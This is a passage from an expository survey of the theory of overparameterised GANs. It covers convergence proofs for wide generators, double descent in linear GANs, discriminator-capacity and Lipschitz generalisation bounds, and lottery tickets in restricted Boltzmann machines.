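times the starting distance. Here η̄ is a rescaled version of η, and both η̄ and μ are at most 1. The bound shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step (geometric convergence), though the proportion is tiny. Even with the largest step sizes, the bound takes about 161,000 steps to fall below the starting distance and then about 69,000 more each time it halves.

Balaji and colleagues proved a similar result for a discriminator that sets u to its optimal value before every generator step. The required width is the same, so in this model the proof doesn't need a wider generator when the discriminator is still learning.

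### How the proof works

Let r = x̄ − ḡ be the remaining error, and let J be the matrix that records how each pixel of ḡ responds to a small change in each trained weight. To a close approximation, one training step does the following:

- u becomes (1 − μ)u + μr
- r becomes r − η J Jᵀ u

If J were constant, these equations would be linear, and standard control theory methods would show whether r shrinks to zero. J changes as W changes, but in a very wide network, each weight needs to move only slightly for the combined output to change a lot. The weights therefore stay close to their starting values, and J stays close to its starting value J₀. The proof first analyses the linear system with J₀, then shows that the real training path stays near the linear one.

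In a single direction of image space, J₀J₀ᵀ multiplies the error by a number s. With μ = 1 and ηs = 0.1, the two equations form a system with eigenvalues of about 0.89 and 0.11. Both are below 1, so the error in that direction eventually falls by about 11% per step.

The argument also depends on conditions unrelated to width. The discriminator's step size must be large compared with the generator's, so that the discriminator keeps up. There must also be a penalty on u, which produces the factor 1 − μ that damps the system. Without the penalty, the eigenvalues would be 1 ± i√(μηs), which have absolute value greater than 1, and the two networks would spiral away from the solution however wide the generator was.

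### What the theorem leaves out

The discriminator compares only the averages of the real and generated data. If the real data are the numbers −1 and +1 in equal shares, a generator that always outputs 0 achieves the best possible value of this objective. For photographs of faces, a single blurred average face would score as well as a varied collection. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their model amounts to matching the first moments (means) of two distributions.

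The result also applies only to the n training images and the n random inputs used with them. It does not bound the distance between the generated distribution and the true one.

The theorem requires layers far wider than those used in practice. For d = 128 random inputs and CIFAR-10 images, which have m = 3,072 pixel values, m d⁴ (log d)³ is about 9 × 10¹³, before multiplying by C, while layers in ordinary GANs have a few hundred filters. The guaranteed probability is also 1 minus several terms, one of which is (n + 5)e^(−m/1500), where n is the number of training images. With m = 3,072 and three or more training images, that term exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at any width.

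The required width is partly a result of keeping V frozen. The average generated image is a combination of V's k columns, so a generator with fewer than m hidden units generally can't match the target average exactly. If V were also trained, one hidden unit would be enough to represent that average. The theorem is therefore evidence that width makes training easier, but not that the task needs a large model.

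A more general version of the theorem covers deep generators, paired with a discriminator that passes images through a deep random network and trains only the final linear layer. Such a GAN would match the averages of many random features, much as the first term of FID compares average features. Balaji and colleagues did not determine how wide the generator must be. They note that even a local equilibrium may not exist when both networks are deep and fully trained, as in practice, and they call how training behaves in that case an open problem.

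### Why exact fits all have the same test error

Once a generator matches its training distribution exactly, extra size no longer changes its test error. The proof by Luzi and colleagues is short. Let q be a distance between distributions that is zero only when they are identical, p_f the fixed training distribution and p_t the true one. If models A and B both reach zero training error, then p_A = p_f = p_B, and so

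q(p_t, p_A) = q(p_t, p_f) = q(p_t, p_B)

The proof uses no property of GANs, so it applies to any generative model that minimises such a distance.

To see what happens before that point, Luzi and colleagues studied a linear GAN, whose generator multiplies k Gaussian random inputs by a matrix. Their data combine a low-dimensional signal with noise in every dimension. Earlier work had shown that the best such generator comes from principal component analysis, which keeps the k directions in which the training data vary most.

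A small example shows why size can hurt. Suppose the data have three dimensions, the signal varies only along the first with variance 4, and noise adds variance 1 to each. The training data then have variances 5, 1 and 1. If we ignore sampling error, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance from the true signal is the sum of the squared differences between standard deviations:

| Random inputs k | Variances generated | Squared distance from the signal |
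|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 5, 1, 0 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 5, 1, 1 | 2.06 |

The best generator has as many inputs as the signal has dimensions, and each additional input reproduces noise. The error therefore falls and then rises as inputs are added. Luzi and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments, with the lowest error near the signal's true dimension. The error became constant once the number of inputs reached the number of training examples, n, because n examples vary in at most n directions.

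This pattern requires more training examples than signal dimensions but fewer than data dimensions. When there are no more examples than signal dimensions, larger generators are always better. Nobody knows the true dimension of a set of photographs, so an engineer can't use the result to choose a generator's size.

### Bringing double descent back

Luzi and colleagues' remedy is pseudo-supervision, which pairs some of the training examples x with random inputs z and penalises the squared difference between G(z) and x. These random pairs do little harm to the linear generator because rotating its Gaussian inputs doesn't change their distribution, so the generated distribution stays the same. Some rotated version of a good generator will therefore send the chosen z to x, provided that z has about the right length, as random vectors in many dimensions nearly always do. This works for up to k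 pairs.

Pairing turns part of the problem into regression, where model size can still affect test error after the model fits the training data exactly. Luzi and colleagues tested this with a 10-dimensional signal in 64 dimensions and 20 training examples. Test error peaked at k = 20 and then fell below that of the same GAN without pairs. When they paired all 20 examples, small generators did badly and large ones did well. A second version of the loss, which kept the original objective for all the data, removed the peak and still gave lower test error than the unpaired GAN. A third version, with fewer restrictions on the generator, produced peaks at k = 20 and k = 64, a pattern called triple descent.

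They also trained 430 nonlinear GANs on 4,096 MNIST digits, changing only the number of random inputs. The GANs trained with pairs showed double descent after 3,000 epochs. They reached their lowest test error after about 750 epochs, compared with about 1,500 without pairs, but the unpaired GANs overtook them at around epoch 2,500. The clearest benefit of pairing was faster training. The evidence for double descent in real GANs is thin because it comes from one small dataset and one measure of quality.

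In the linear theory, size means the number of random inputs, but engineers usually enlarge a GAN by adding filters or layers. The constant-error theorem assumes a distance that is zero only for identical distributions, but a GAN measures distance with a discriminator of limited size, which can fail to detect large differences.

### What a discriminator of limited size can detect

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that how much a discriminator can miss depends on its number of parameters. They define generalisation as a small gap between the distance measured on samples and the distance between the full distributions.

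By this definition, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from Goodfellow and colleagues' analysis doesn't generalise. For a Gaussian in many dimensions, the divergence between the distribution and any sample of realistic size is log 2, its largest possible value. A perfect generator can therefore get the worst possible score on samples, while a copy of the training set gets a perfect one. The Wasserstein distance doesn't generalise either.

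Arora and colleagues replaced these with the neural net distance, the largest difference in average score that any discriminator in a given class can find. For discriminators with p parameters, the sample value is within ε of the true value if the number of training examples is at least of order

p log(p/ε)/ε²

The bound holds because a class with p parameters contains a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators, so a large enough sample gives accurate averages for all of them at once. The generator's size doesn't appear in the bound because the generator receives information about the data only through the discriminator. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) contains a similar bound and describes the resulting trade-off, in which a small class of discriminators generalises well but detects fewer differences between real and generated data.

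As measured by a discriminator with p parameters, a list of about p/ε² images, ignoring logarithms, can also be within ε of the true distribution. For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 million images. The generator can therefore fool the discriminator with a limited set of images. Arora and colleagues point out that giving the discriminator more training examples doesn't help, because the limit is its capacity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, similarly cautions that a small distance may mean either that the generator is good or that the discriminators are too weak.

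The guarantee doesn't apply to ordinary image datasets such as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, not 100 million. A discriminator that is too large for its data can memorise it, as BigGAN's did with its ImageNet training images.

*Loss-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Networks on Lipschitz Densities* (2017) gives a bound in which the number of random input samples must grow roughly in proportion to the generator's number of parameters. Researchers can draw these inputs without limit, so the bound is not an argument for a small generator.

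### How large a generator must be to win

Arora and colleagues also asked whether an equilibrium exists in which the discriminator can do no better than guess. If a single generator can produce nearly any fixed image, then a mixture of about p log(p/ε)/ε² such generators can win against every discriminator with p parameters. They then combined these generators into one network by adding a layer that selects one at random. If each small generator also has p parameters, the combined network has on the order of p² parameters, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on ε.

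This size is sufficient but not necessary, and the construction gives little insight into learning. Its generators each produce almost a single image, so the winning network is in effect a stored list of pictures. The theorem also proves only that such an equilibrium exists. Arora and colleagues call it "widely open" whether training finds one.

The proof inspired an experiment on how to spend extra parameters. They trained a mixture of five DCGAN generators against five discriminators on CIFAR-10 and measured the Inception Score, for which higher is better:

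| Model | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| One DCGAN | 7.16 |
| One DCGAN with five times the parameters | 7.34 |
| Mixture of five DCGANs | 7.72 |
| Real images | 11.24 |

The single large DCGAN did worse than the mixture even after a search over 27 combinations of training settings. The arrangement of the parameters therefore mattered more here than their number, which fits the BigGAN-deep result.

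### Bounds that don't count parameters

Another group of bounds uses a limit on how sharply a network's output can change instead of the number of parameters. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. In *Generalization of GANs and overparameterized models under Lipschitz continuity*, Than and Vu (2021) object that bounds like those of Arora and colleagues depend heavily on the discriminator's capacity and apply only to the best possible discriminator, which real training never reaches. Than and Vu derive bounds that apply to any generator and discriminator, and show that the gap between training loss and expected loss shrinks as the Lipschitz constant of the whole GAN loss falls.

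For a network, this constant is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, if the activation functions don't amplify changes. With ten layers, the upper limit is about 0.35 if each norm is 0.9 and about 0.001 if each is 0.5. Than and Vu conclude that deeper networks can generalise better. They also conclude that, for networks with suitable norm limits or dropout, a depth proportional to the logarithm of the number of examples is enough to keep the amount of data needed from growing exponentially with the number of dimensions. This would help to explain why spectral normalisation, which SNGAN uses to limit the discriminator, works so well.

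However, a generator's Lipschitz constant can be too small. A generator with a constant of 0.001 turns two random inputs that are 10 units apart into images at most 0.01 apart, so almost all its images look the same. It is useless despite its excellent generalisation bound. Than and Vu saw a milder form of this problem in their experiments, where too much spectral normalisation made the networks underfit. They leave open whether training finds a good solution, and suggest Balaji and colleagues' theorem as a possible way to answer that question.

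*Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) adds that limiting a network's Lipschitz constant can't guarantee generalisation by itself. Scaling up a whole ReLU classifier doesn't change its decisions but can greatly increase its Lipschitz constant, and therefore its generalisation bound. The paper recommends also controlling the stable rank, which measures how evenly a weight matrix spreads its strength over different directions and doesn't change with scaling.

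Theoretical error bounds can cover overparameterised networks when the norms of their weights are limited. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks* (2022) derives regression error bounds that hold even when a network has more weights than training examples, and applies a similar analysis to GANs. *A Wasserstein perspective of Vanilla GANs* (2024) explains why GANs can do well on high-dimensional data that lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions, as photographs are often assumed to do. As in the linear GAN, the data's intrinsic dimension matters rather than the number of pixels.

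### A solvable model of lottery tickets

The closest thing to a theory of lottery tickets in a generative model covers restricted Boltzmann machines. These have a layer of visible units for the data and a layer of hidden units, and they assign low energy to likely data points. They aren't trained against a second network, so the theory doesn't cover GANs. *Modeling Structured Data Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines in the Teacher-Student Setting* and a later thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, analyse a "student" machine that learns from a "teacher". Each hidden unit has a pattern, which is the set of weights connecting it to the visible units.

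When the teacher's patterns are unrelated to one another, a student with fewer hidden units than the teacher leaves some patterns unlearned, while one with more does as well as one with the same number, but no better. The student's size doesn't affect how much data it needs to begin learning. These results come from approximate methods of statistical physics, not rigorous proofs, though simulations mostly support them.

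The pruning experiment in this model removes whole hidden units instead of single weights. A teacher with four hidden units trained a student with eight. The ticket consisted of the four student units whose patterns had the largest norms after training, reset to their starting values. It initially outperformed four freshly initialized units, but this lead disappeared with further training. The lead was smaller when the teacher's patterns were slightly correlated. The patterns that learned fastest did not start especially close to the teacher's, so the ticket's advantage may come from where its starting weights lie on the loss surface, as Frankle and Carbin suggested for classifiers.

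### Missing guarantees

The lottery ticket hypothesis remains unproved for classifiers, and the gaps are wider for generative models.

No one seems to have proved that a GAN contains a sparse subnetwork that trains as well as the dense GAN. A proof would have to show that, for most random starting weights, some mask exists with which gradient descent-ascent reaches an equally good generator. The existence theorems for strong tickets don't cover training, because they leave the weights frozen. Balaji and colleagues' general theorem could in principle apply to a masked generator, since it requires only that J is well behaved near the starting weights. But their probability argument relies on independent random weights, and iterative magnitude pruning chooses its mask after training, so the weights it keeps are no longer an ordinary random draw.

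There also seems to be no theorem linking a ticket's sparsity to the quality of the distribution it learns. Arora and colleagues' bound depends on the discriminator's parameters, and Than and Vu's depends on Lipschitz constants. Neither includes the share of weights removed from the generator. Pruning can even raise the Lipschitz bound. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of about 1.41, and replacing the −1 with 0 raises it to about 1.62.

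No known theorem gives a sharp minimum size for a realistic generative model. The restricted Boltzmann machine has a clear minimum, the teacher's number of hidden units, but only because another machine of the same kind produced the data. In Balaji and colleagues' model with CIFAR-10-sized images and frozen output weights, a generator generally needs at least 3,072 hidden units to match the average image, while the sufficient width in their theorem is more than 10¹³. The proved upper and lower limits on the required width therefore differ by a factor of billions, even for a GAN that learns only an average.
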